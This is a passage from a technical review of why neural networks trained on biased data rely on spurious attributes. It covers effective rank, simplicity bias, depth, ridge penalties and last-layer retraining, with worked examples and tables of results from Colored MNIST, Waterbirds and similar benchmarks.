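The strict version is false for two classes with two values of the spurious attribute. In the two-number code for Waterbirds, the bird and the background are each +1 or −1. Bias-aligned images lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and bias-conflicting ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair lies on a line through the origin, so both ranks are 1. Step 6 fails because a conflicting background is always the opposite of the expected one, so the label predicts it perfectly. With ten classes, a conflicting colour can be any of nine, so the label predicts it only weakly.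 Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues test their method on CelebA as well as on ten-class data, but CelebA has two hair labels and two sexes, so this argument gives no difference in rank there.

The theorem describes the directions in which samples could vary, so measuring the rank of both groups on a finite dataset could easily reverse the inequality. For example, Waterbirds has 240 bias-conflicting training images, so their representations can have a rank of at most 240. The 4,555 bias-aligned images could reach a rank of 2,048 in a layer of that width.

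Even with a sound proof, the theorem would not explain what Park and colleagues measured. They compared datasets with different shares of bias-conflicting samples. In the digit and colour code, the ordinary rank is 18 at every bias ratio in their experiments, because a few bias-conflicting samples are enough to make the code vary in all 18 directions. The rank drops to 9 only when no such samples remain. Only effective rank falls gradually. The theorem also doesn't involve training, so it can at most support the explanation that the data are redundant.

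### Redundancy in the data or selection by training

Under the redundancy explanation, a network trained on biased data still encodes digit and colour as well as any other network, but its input images vary in fewer independent ways. Under the selection explanation, training changes the network so that it encodes colour strongly and digit weakly or not at all. This would lower the rank because a 7 can have many shapes but only one matching colour, so a network that switches from shape to colour has less to represent. Training might favour this switch because it tends towards low-rank solutions. Both explanations could be partly true.

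The first version of the paper, which Park and colleagues posted in October 2022, includes two relevant experiments that are not in the 2024 conference version. In one, they reversed the task, making colour the label and the digit the spurious attribute. The effective rank was low from the start and did not fall as the correlation grew.

Redundancy alone does not explain why the rank did not fall in the reversed task. The digit and colour code represents both attributes in the same way, so its effective rank falls from 18 to 11.6 at a bias ratio of 99% whichever of them is the label. If the networks had encoded both attributes and the images had been biased, the rank should have fallen in the reversed task too. A network trained to name colours apparently encodes little about the digit even when digit and colour are independent, so there is nothing to compress when the two are correlated.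 What a network encodes therefore depends on its task, as the selection explanation requires.

The experiment is less informative about the original task, though, because a rank that is already near its minimum cannot fall much further for any reason. A network trained to recognise digits may still also encode colour when colours are random, and redundancy in the images could then produce a good part of the fall. Park and colleagues mention an evaluation set with randomly paired digits and colours in the reversed task, but they don't say that they used it to compute the ranks. If they did, and used a similar one for the original task, that would rule out redundancy.

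In the other experiment, Park and colleagues removed bias-aligned images from the training set, which made it smaller but less biased. For example, removing 90% of the bias-aligned images from a set with 9,900 of them and 100 bias-conflicting ones lowers the bias ratio from 99% to 91%. They found that the effective rank followed the ratio of bias-conflicting to bias-aligned images rather than the size of the dataset. Accuracy on unbiased test images also followed this ratio.

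This makes it unlikely that the rank simply reflects the amount of training data, but it does not separate redundancy from selection. In the digit and colour code, lowering the bias ratio from 99% to 91% raises the effective rank from 11.6 to 14.6 without any training.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) provides more direct evidence for selection because it measured what the representations contain instead of their rank. It trained networks with ERM on coloured digits at increasing correlation strengths, and estimated how much information the representations had about the label and about the spurious attribute. As the correlation strengthened, the information about the spurious attribute rose and the information about the label fell, as did worst-group accuracy. The representations went from depending mostly on the digit to depending mostly on the spurious attribute, even though the networks were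 trained only to predict the label.

Redundancy in the images would not produce this result. When two attributes nearly always agree, any representation informative about one is also informative about the other, so redundancy pushes the two estimates together. They can move apart only if the network treats the attributes differently. Selection therefore probably occurs in networks like Park and colleagues', but this result doesn't show how much it lowers the effective rank.

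Park and colleagues also changed the rank without changing the dataset. They trained networks with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that makes the representations of two altered copies of an image similar and those of different images dissimilar. Its temperature setting controls how much training concentrates on the images that are hardest to tell apart. On two face datasets, UTKFace and CelebA, raising the temperature lowered both the effective rank and the accuracy on bias-conflicting samples. The images were equally redundant at every temperature, so the differences must come from training.

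This shows that training can lower rank and increase bias together, but not that one causes the other. A high temperature may make it harder for the network to learn fine distinctions, including those that bias-conflicting samples require. Penalising large weights more strongly also reduced both quantities on UTKFace, but not on CelebA. When Park and colleagues trained the components of the representation to be less correlated, which should raise the rank, the network did not become less biased.

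A network's answers can also become biased without any change in its representations. Park and colleagues trained a SimCLR network on Colored MNIST with random colours, froze it, and fitted two linear classifiers to its representations. The one fitted on images with random colours was right on about 96% of both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting test images. The one fitted at a bias ratio of 99.5% was right on 99.8% of bias-aligned images but only 70.0% of bias-conflicting ones. Both classifiers use the same representations, so the effective rank on any given set of images is the same for both and cannot be used to detect selection made in fitting the classifier.

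A network can also become less biased while its representations become more compact. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that larger learning rates made networks more robust to spurious correlations. The networks' representations used core features better, separated the classes more clearly, and were more compressible. Compressibility is not the same as effective rank, but the result is consistent with neural collapse, because a network that maps each class to a single point based on the core attribute is both low-rank and unbiased.

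Neural collapse could also explain part of the fall on Colored MNIST, because Park and colleagues trained their small network for the same number of steps at every bias ratio. At the 99% ratio, colour alone gives the right answer for almost every training image, so the network probably fits most of its training data sooner than at lower ratios and has collapsed further when training stops. This effect of training would depend on how soon the network fits its data as well as on which attribute it uses.

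Computing the effective rank of both networks on the same images, with colours assigned at random, would distinguish redundancy from selection. In the digit and colour code, for example, suppose one network trained at a bias ratio of 99% encodes both attributes at full strength, and another encodes the digit at a tenth of the strength of the colour.

| Network trained at a 99% bias ratio | Effective rank on images with 99% bias | Effective rank on images with random colours |
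|---|---|---|
| Encodes digit and colour equally | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| Encodes the digit at a tenth of the strength | 9.7 | 12.2 |

A network trained on random colours that encodes digit and colour equally has an effective rank of 18 on randomly coloured images. Both biased networks have lower ranks than this on biased images, so both seem to have lost dimensions. On randomly coloured images, only the biased network that encodes the digit more weakly has a lower rank.

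The test is more conclusive when the rank falls than when it does not. A network that encodes only the digit and a network that encodes only the colour both have an effective rank of 9 on images with random colours, although the second has lost the core attribute entirely. Equal ranks would therefore require linear probes for each attribute. It would also help to test the network trained on random colours with the biased images. Its weights are the same for both sets of images, so any fall in its effective rank must come from the images.

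## Simplicity bias and the preference for low rank

When a network trained on biased data encodes colour instead of shape, the usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features (here, colour) even when more complex ones predict as well or better. Connecting this tendency with rank requires three premises.

1. Spurious attributes are often simpler than core attributes.
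2. Simple attributes occupy a few strong directions, while complex ones spread over many weaker directions.
3. Training prefers solutions that use a few strong directions.

If all three hold, a network trained on biased data will tend to rely on the spurious attribute, and its representations will have low effective rank. But "simple" must mean the same thing in the first two premises, and researchers use the word in several ways.

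### Meanings of "simple"

- **Learned early.** *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes networks that learn simple functions before complex ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a related measure, under which a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it.
- **Computable by a simple function.** Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the straight pieces in a decision boundary. The simplicity of a feature depends on the smallest number of pieces that gives the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.
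- **Low-dimensional.** Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, call a network biased towards simplicity if its output depends on only a few directions of the input, although the remaining directions also predict the label.
- **Strong.** Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, link simplicity to large eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, as Holstege and colleagues do.

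Colour is simpler than digit shape in all four senses. Suppose the strokes of MNIST digits are either red or blue. The total brightness of the red pixels minus that of the blue pixels gives the colour, so a linear function along a single direction is enough, whereas recognising ten digits requires comparing many pixels. Colour is also stronger, because changing it alters every pixel of a stroke. With random colours, MNIST's pixel statistics imply that the variance along the colour direction is about seven times that along the strongest direction of shape. Networks also learn colour from fewer examples. When Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell low digits from high ones, with colour as an imperfect clue, the networks relied on colour with small training sets and on shape with larger ones.

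The four senses no longer coincide if the clue is simple but faint. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that identified the digit. A linear function can read the label from these ten positions, which vary in only nine dimensions. But the variance along each of those dimensions is 0.1, compared with about 5 for the strongest direction of shape. A convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied on shape alone for much of its training before it began to use the pixel. It learned shape first because shape was the stronger feature, even though the pixel needed a simpler function.

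The pixel is therefore a counterexample to the premise that simple attributes occupy strong directions, at least if "simple" describes the function. The premise holds for colour because colour happens to cover many pixels. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias need carefully controlled datasets, so it is hard to check how often the different senses of "simple" agree in ordinary data.

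### Networks that ignore complex features

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which every feature predicts the label, but some features need more complicated functions than others. In one dataset, any of the 50 coordinates is enough to classify every example correctly. The first coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 is divided into five regions, or slabs, that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four thresholds.

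Shuffling a coordinate's values among the examples tests whether a trained network used that coordinate. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all the slab coordinates had no effect, even in a version with 249 of them. The networks could learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear coordinate was missing.

The same happened with images that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle images alone. Simplicity bias can even reduce accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training set. When the linear coordinate predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time and seven-slab coordinates always did, networks still used only the linear one, and their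 test accuracy was about 95%.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, using data with a linear coordinate and a three-slab coordinate. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate are large, while those on the slab coordinate remain close to their small initial values. This holds even if the linear coordinate separates the classes by a much smaller margin than the slab coordinate. The result therefore supports a preference for features that need simple functions, rather than for strong directions.

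Networks can also learn a complex feature when a simple one does not fully determine the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network on images that paired each handwritten digit with two kinds of photograph. A 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats, and the photograph determined the label. When tested on all combinations, the network labeled 99.7% of the images containing a 1 as a car or a cat, and nearly all dogs shown with a 1 as cats. It had used the digit to narrow down the options and the photograph to choose between them. Bias-conflicting samples also require the complex feature, but they make up only a small part of the data. Once the simple feature fits most samples, little loss remains to drive further learning, an effect called gradient starvation.

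None of this shows that spurious attributes are simple. Shah and colleagues state that as a hypothesis, and their datasets contain no natural spurious attribute. Marty and colleagues show that it can be false. They start from the idea that a learner minimises the length of a description of the training labels,

total length = L + N × b,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and b is the average number of bits per label needed to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.6 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The colour rule gives the shorter description up to 2,000 examples, and the shape rule beyond that.

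Marty and colleagues estimated these quantities for real networks, and the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the observed ones. In one experiment, the spurious attribute was a watermark chosen from a set of random patterns that a network had to memorise before it could use them. The watermark predicted the label better than shape did but was harder to learn. Simplicity bias led networks to rely on shape at intermediate training set sizes, but they switched to the watermark when they had more data.

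### Depth and low-rank embeddings

Huh and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that deep networks are biased towards low rank. They began with untrained networks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers, each layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs. For each depth they drew 4,096 sets of random weights, passed 256 random inputs through each network, and computed the spectral entropy of the resulting Gram matrix of similarities. The entropies shifted downwards as depth increased, both for linear networks and for networks with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and with both normally and uniformly distributed weights.

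The reason is easiest to see in a linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another. Suppose each layer is a 2×2 matrix that stretches one direction twice as much as the other, and the favoured direction is the same in every layer. After one layer the two singular values have a ratio of 2, and the effective rank is 1.89. After four layers the ratio is 16 and the effective rank is 1.25. Random layers do not line up like this, but the singular values of their product still become more unequal as many layers are multiplied together. Huh and colleagues prove that the effective rank of the combined weights never rises with depth in linear networks of unlimited width.

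This difference persisted after training. As nonlinear networks trained on a regression task to zero training error, their entropies moved towards the rank of the target function, but deeper networks still ended with lower entropies. The networks had therefore learned different solutions that fitted the training data equally well. The same relationship between depth and rank appeared with six nonlinear activation functions.

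They also checked whether gradient descent was responsible for the lower rank of deeper networks. Using linear networks, they compared SGD, two other common gradient methods, a method that approximates curvature, an evolutionary search, and random search, which kept the best of 100,000 random networks. Deeper networks had lower rank under every method. In another test, they gave shallow linear networks initial weights as low in rank as those of a 32-layer network, but the shallow networks still reached higher ranks than the deep ones. Some of the deepest networks did not fully fit the training data in that test, so incomplete training may explain part of the difference.

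Huh and colleagues conjecture that low-rank solutions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings in deeper networks, and that almost any search is therefore more likely to find one. The experiments with random weights support this directly, but it remains a conjecture for trained nonlinear networks.

They claim only that the network's embeddings, their name for the representations at the last hidden layer, have low effective rank, not that the network computes a simple function. A network can have low-rank embeddings and still compute a complicated function. For example, a network that solved a five-slab task could represent each input as +1 or −1 at its last hidden layer. Those representations would have rank 1, although the function that produces them needs four thresholds. A preference for low-rank embeddings therefore does not by itself favour colour over shape, because a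 network can encode either in a few directions.

Huh and colleagues mostly present low rank as an advantage. They replaced each layer of an image classifier with four consecutive linear layers, which adds depth without changing what the network can compute. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose from 57.0% to 63.5%. The gain was smaller for networks that were already deep, and the change lowered accuracy for those with 34 or more layers. Depth also made it harder to fit linear functions of high rank. They argue that low rank helps when the relationship to be learned also has low rank. None of their experiments includes a spurious attribute.

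### The effect of the training method

A penalty on large weights gives deep networks a further reason to prefer low rank. Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, study linear networks with L layers. The smallest total squared weight that can produce a matrix with singular values sᵢ is

L × Σ sᵢ^(2/L).

With two layers, the penalty is 4 for either a single singular value of 2 or two singular values of 1. With four layers, the penalty is 5.7 for the single value and 8 for the two values, so it favours concentrating everything in one direction.

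Wang and Jacot prove that with more than two layers, a small enough penalty and a small enough learning rate, SGD can move from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one but cannot move back. They caution that this move can take an extremely long time to occur. If training continued forever, the rank would eventually fall too low to fit the data. Their theorem applies to filling in missing entries of a matrix, a task in which no attribute competes with another.

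Gradient descent also learns strong directions first, which is closer to what the third premise requires. Consider a linear network with two layers, small initial weights and inputs with equal variance in every direction. If s measures how strongly a direction of the input covaries with the target, the network's use of that direction, a, grows at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Starting from a = 0.001, the network half learns a direction with s = 10 at time 0.46, and one with s = 1 at time 3.45. The order depends on covariance with the label as well as on strength. An attribute that tracks the label imperfectly but is much stronger than the core attribute can still have a larger covariance with the label, in which case the network learns it first.

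The order in which directions are learned depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent optimiser used to train some large language models, adjusts each update so that its nonzero singular values are about equal. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a simplified version, in which a direction of strength s takes time proportional to √s to learn. All directions grow at the same speed, so weaker ones finish first because they have a smaller value to reach.

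In the experiment with the added pixel, SGD relied on the pixel less than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but more than Muon did when it was brighter. A preference for strong directions thus helps when the core attribute is stronger than the spurious one and hurts when it is weaker. In a separate task with linear networks, SGD reached a solution of rank about 4, the dimension of the underlying problem, while simplified Muon reached a much higher effective rank and generalised worse to new combinations of inputs and outputs.

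Huh and colleagues found that depth lowers the rank under many optimisers. They varied depth for each optimiser, so their finding is compatible with the choice of optimiser also changing the rank at a given depth. They did not test an optimiser that equalises its updates.

### Dependence on a few directions of the input

Morwani and colleagues study how many input directions a network uses, rather than how many directions its representation has. Let P project the input onto a small set of directions and P⊥ project it onto the rest. They define simplicity bias by three conditions.

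1. P has a rank much smaller than the number of input dimensions.
2. If one takes the part in P from one input and the part in P⊥ from another, the network's output is nearly the same as for the first input alone.
3. A separate network trained only on the part in P⊥ predicts the label accurately.

The last condition is essential because a linear classifier with two classes always depends on a single direction. Low-dimensional dependence therefore means little unless the network also leaves useful information unused.

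Their theorems concern networks with one hidden layer and data whose coordinates are independent within each class. One coordinate is at least γ for one class and at most −γ for the other, so a threshold on it separates the classes. No other coordinate separates the classes linearly, but at least one can separate them with a more complicated rule.

What they can prove depends on the size of the initial weights. In the rich regime, the hidden weights change substantially and adapt to the data. If γ is at least 1 and training converges, under some technical conditions, an infinitely wide network ends with only two kinds of hidden unit, and its output is

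f(x) = [ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)).

Only the linearly separable coordinate x₁ appears, however many other coordinates there are. The proof relies on an earlier result that this kind of training maximises the margin, the smallest amount by which the network classifies any example correctly.

In the lazy regime, the hidden weights barely move and the network acts like a linear model on fixed features. Morwani and colleagues prove a result in this regime for one specific dataset, in which every coordinate except the simple one, x₁, is 0 for one class and ±1 for the other. The predicted label depends only on x₁ if the number of dimensions is large and γ is at least 7. When the classes are equally common, this makes the variance of x₁ at least 49, compared with 0.5 for each of the others, so the theorem's assumptions make the simple coordinate by far the strongest as well.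 The theorem supports the claim that training prefers a coordinate with both properties.

They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 image network pretrained on ImageNet. In the rich regime, the effective rank of the hidden weights fell sharply, and P consisted of the weights' strongest directions. In the lazy regime, the weights kept a high rank, so the researchers searched for a suitable P by optimisation. They also tested on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), a two-class version of Imagenette, and Shah and colleagues' images of digits and vehicles.

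| Dataset | Regime | Directions in P | Accuracy (%) | After swapping the rest (%) | After swapping P (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette | Rich | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 49.5 |
| | Lazy | 1 | 92.8 | 90.1 | 52.1 |
| Imagenette | Rich | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 |
| | Lazy | 15 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 11.9 |
| Waterbirds | Rich | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 |
| | Lazy | 6 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 62.4 |
| Digits and vehicles | Rich | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 |
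| | Lazy | 2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 49.8 |

On Waterbirds, three of the 2,048 directions preserve nearly all of the accuracy. Swapping those three between images reduces accuracy to 62.5%, which is no better than chance, because two random test images show the same kind of bird about 65% of the time. A second network trained on the remaining directions also reached high accuracy.

The experiment does not show that the three directions encode the background. If the accuracies come from the standard test set without reweighting, the directions must mostly encode the bird, since the background alone would give only 50% accuracy. A network can therefore depend on few directions and still use the core attribute. The lazy networks also show that it can do so without low-rank weights. Morwani and colleagues calculate effective rank from squared singular values and apply it to weights rather than representations,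 so their ranks are not comparable with those of Park and colleagues.

### Covariance and the ridge penalty

Bombari and Mondelli calculate how much spurious correlation a model learns. They study linear regression on inputs with a core part and a spurious part, where the label depends only on the core part and noise. The model minimises the squared error plus a ridge penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients.

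To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part of each input with one from an unrelated example, and compute the covariance 𝒞 between the model's output and the original label. Any covariance that remains must come from the spurious part. For large datasets with about as many examples as dimensions, up to a constant factor, 𝒞 is close to

θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ Pₛ Σ θ*,

where θ* contains the true coefficients, Σ is the covariance matrix of the whole input, and Pₛ keeps only the spurious part. The number τ is an effective penalty, which is larger than λ because limited data have a similar effect to a stronger penalty.

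The formula is easier to read with one core number of variance 1 and one spurious number of variance v. If their correlation is ρ and data are unlimited, so that τ = λ, it becomes

𝒞 = λρ²v / [(1 + λ)(v + λ) − ρ²v].

For a correlation of 0.9, this gives the following values.

| Ridge penalty λ | Spurious variance 0.09 | Spurious variance 1 | Spurious variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
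| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Without a penalty, the model puts all its weight on the core number, because the spurious one adds nothing once the core is known. A penalty makes the spurious number useful, especially if it is strong and so needs only a small coefficient. A very large penalty shrinks every coefficient, so 𝒞 falls again. The spurious attribute has the same correlation with the core throughout the table, so the differences between columns come only from its strength.

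In high dimensions, Bombari and Mondelli derive an upper bound on 𝒞 that rises with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious part's covariance and falls as the core part leaves more of the spurious part's variance unexplained. They also prove that, given enough data and a core part with equal variance in all directions, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test loss lies in a range where 𝒞 is positive and increases with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by ordinary validation will therefore leave some reliance on the spurious attribute, because the attribute improves prediction while the correlation holds.

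Neural networks can learn spurious correlations without any explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli explain this using random-features models, which have a wide hidden layer with fixed random weights and train only the output layer. They prove that such a model behaves like linear regression with a positive ridge penalty even when the explicit penalty λ is zero. This effective penalty grows as the hidden layer's activation function becomes more nonlinear. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 800 input dimensions, the effective penalty fell from about 0.05 with a clearly nonlinear activation to about 0.005 with a nearly linear one, and the model's reliance on the spurious correlation fell from noticeable to almost none.

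*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also derives simplicity bias from covariance matrices with a few dominant eigenvalues, but in the lazy regime. It assumes that separate sets of weights process the core and spurious features, so the features cannot compete within a shared hidden layer.

Bombari and Mondelli ran the most direct test of whether a direction's strength matters, using photographs of boats and trucks. They partly whitened the backgrounds, which spread their variance more evenly over directions, and then trained linear and random-features models with the same penalty. Both models relied more on the background when its strongest direction held a larger share of its variance. This supports the premise that training prefers strong directions, for models with fixed features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural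 Networks* (Yunis, 2026) provides some evidence that strong directions also matter in deep networks, which learn their features. Yunis trained networks on Shah and colleagues' digits and photographs in successive rounds, treating the strongest singular directions as the features already learned. Linear probes recovered much more information about the photographs from the middle layers of networks trained in later rounds.

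## Whether the other features are lost or only weakly encoded

A network that classifies birds by the background of the photograph may no longer encode the bird, or may encode it too weakly for its classifier to use. A feature is lost if no decoder can recover it from the representation, and weakly encoded if a decoder can recover it but it lies along low-variance directions that a classifier tends to ignore.

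Effective rank falls whether the other features are lost or only weakly encoded. Suppose a network represents each image with two numbers, and the first is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The table shows four possibilities for the second number, using images in which birds and backgrounds are paired at random.

| Second number | Effective rank | Best possible accuracy on the bird |
|---|---|---|
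| Bird, ±1 | 2 | 100% |
| Bird, ±0.1 | 1.36 | 100% |
| Random noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 1.36 | 50% |
| Always 0 | 1 | 50% |

An effective rank of 1.36 is therefore possible whether the representation encodes the bird perfectly or not at all. When the bird is encoded as ±0.1 instead of ±1, the ridge penalty on the coefficient required to predict it is 100 times as large, and gradient descent initially learns to use that direction 100 times more slowly.

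Whether a decoder can recover a weak feature depends on the noise along that feature's direction. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a bird signal of ±0.1 limits accuracy to 84%, whereas noise of 0.01 has practically no effect.

Whether a feature counts as lost also depends on the decoder. Suppose a network keeps only one number, 0.8 × background + 0.2 × bird. The four combinations give 1, 0.6, −0.6 and −1, so a nonlinear decoder can always identify the bird, but a linear one is right at most 75% of the time. A failed linear probe therefore does not prove that a feature is lost. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) similarly argues that if a trained network still fails when its irrelevant inputs are masked, a different readout might succeed.

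A successful probe can also mislead, because some features can be decoded even from a network with random weights. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) decoded a simple feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

### Reconstructing digits from biased representations

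Park and colleagues tested what biased representations contain by turning them back into images. They trained three networks on Colored MNIST: one with random background colours, one with a bias ratio of 95%, and one with the same bias ratio and the rank loss added. They then froze each network and trained a decoder to reconstruct bias-conflicting images from its representations.

The decoder reproduced both the digit and the colour from the network trained normally on biased data. From the network trained with the rank loss, it produced a blurred digit whose class had changed to the one that usually goes with the background colour. The digit was therefore still recoverable after normal training, but apparently not after the rank was forced down.

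The first result is less surprising given that Park and colleagues' ERM networks still classified 88% of unbiased test images correctly at a bias ratio of 95%, so their representations must have encoded the digit. A ratio of 99.5%, where accuracy was only 14%, would have been a harder test.

The second result does not quite prove that the digit was lost. If colour predicted the digit in the decoder's training images, the decoder could have relied on colour and ignored weakly encoded information about the digit, just as a classifier can. Training the decoder on randomly coloured images would rule this out.

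### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the other features could be recovered in harder cases. They used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half as the spurious attribute and a more complex picture in the other half as the core attribute. A network without pretraining had a worst-group accuracy of 0% when the two halves always agreed in training.

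They then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen representations, using data with equally many samples from each group. When the core attribute was 7 versus 9 or coat versus dress, this classifier had high worst-group accuracy even though the network's training data contained no bias-conflicting images. It failed to distinguish cars from trucks, the images Shah and colleagues had used. But when 1% of the training images were bias-conflicting, the classifier could also identify the vehicle, with nearly the accuracy of a network trained without the digits.

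Kirichenko and colleagues also use this procedure to repair networks, and call it Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They train the network with ERM, discard the last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression on held-out data with equal numbers from every group. A penalty sets many of the coefficients to zero. The table gives their results, including those for CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not and the spurious attribute is the mention of demographic groups.

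| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM (%) | Worst-group accuracy, DFR (%) | Average accuracy, ERM (%) | Average accuracy, DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Only the last layer changed, so the representations must already have contained the information behind these gains. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DFR does about as well as group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues), which trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst group. Group DRO needs group labels for all the training data. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ERM more broadly with methods designed for group robustness, and found that core attributes were about as recoverable from the ERM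 representations. Architecture and pretraining made a large difference.

### Simple features take up more variance

If a network encodes the core attribute well enough for a new classifier to use, it is not obvious why its own classifier relies on it so little. Lampinen and colleagues partly explain this. They trained a small network to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

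The easy and hard features predicted different labels, so redundancy does not explain why the hard one was weakly encoded. The order of learning partly explains it. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed but did not close. Features present in 10% of the data also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it.

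They also removed the weaker directions from the representation. With only the two strongest principal components (the perpendicular directions with the most variance), the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature required at least four components. A strong enough constraint on rank can therefore erase a weakly encoded feature, which fits Park and colleagues' blurred digits.

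The pattern has exceptions. In images of single objects, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in convolutional networks without skip connections. In ResNets, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although they too learned colour first. This order reversed when ResNets were trained on images with several objects and two-way labels. In small networks trained with dropout (which switches off random units during training) and the Adam optimiser, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one. One therefore cannot assume, without measuring, that the core attribute is the weaker one.

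Unequal variance also affects later classifiers. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers on frozen representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers strongly favoured the easy one. A new last layer fitted to biased data is therefore likely to favour the easy feature again.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that balanced data are essential. They varied the size of the bias-conflicting groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the bias-aligned groups, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Earlier reports of gains without group labels mostly came from methods that balanced the groups indirectly, for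 example by giving more weight to samples that the first model misclassified.

Hill and colleagues originally suspected that refitting helps because neural collapse affects training images but not held-out ones. But they found no strong evidence of collapse on the four datasets in the table above, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Collapse is therefore unlikely to explain why ERM classifiers do badly on these datasets.

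### Where the recoverable features come from

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about training on biased data than it seems, because the network had already learned from ImageNet. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, refitted the last layer before and after ERM training on Waterbirds. The pretrained network already encoded the birds well enough for about 93% accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds, and training raised this by only 1.81 percentage points, to 95.0%.

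Refitting achieves much less without pretraining. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained an 18-layer network on Waterbirds from random weights. DFR raised its accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 67.4% to 73.3%. Group DRO reached only 76.7%, so the main obstacle for any method was probably learning to recognise birds from fewer than 5,000 photographs.

Training on biased data can even damage features that a pretrained network already has. Ye and colleagues explain this with a linear model in which the label is the core attribute plus noise of variance c. The spurious attribute is the label plus noise of variance s in the training data, and only the noise when the correlation disappears. Training error is lowest when the core attribute has a weight of s/(c + s) and the spurious attribute has a weight of c/(c + s).

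Suppose the network compresses this mixture into one number, so that a new last layer can only rescale it.

- **Core attribute less noisy (c = 1, s = 4).** The weights are 0.8 for the core and 0.2 for the spurious attribute. Multiplying by 1.25 restores the core to full weight and leaves the spurious noise with a weight of 0.25. The noise adds 0.25² × 4 = 0.25 to an unavoidable error of 1.
- **Core attribute noisier (c = 4, s = 1).** The weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Restoring the core now takes a factor of 5, which raises the weight of the spurious noise to 4. The noise adds 16 to an unavoidable error of 4. A smaller factor would add less noise but would recover only part of the core.

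Ye and colleagues prove that if the core attribute is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after refitting is eventually at most 1 + c/s times the minimum. If the core attribute is noisier, they prove a lower bound on the error that can far exceed the minimum.

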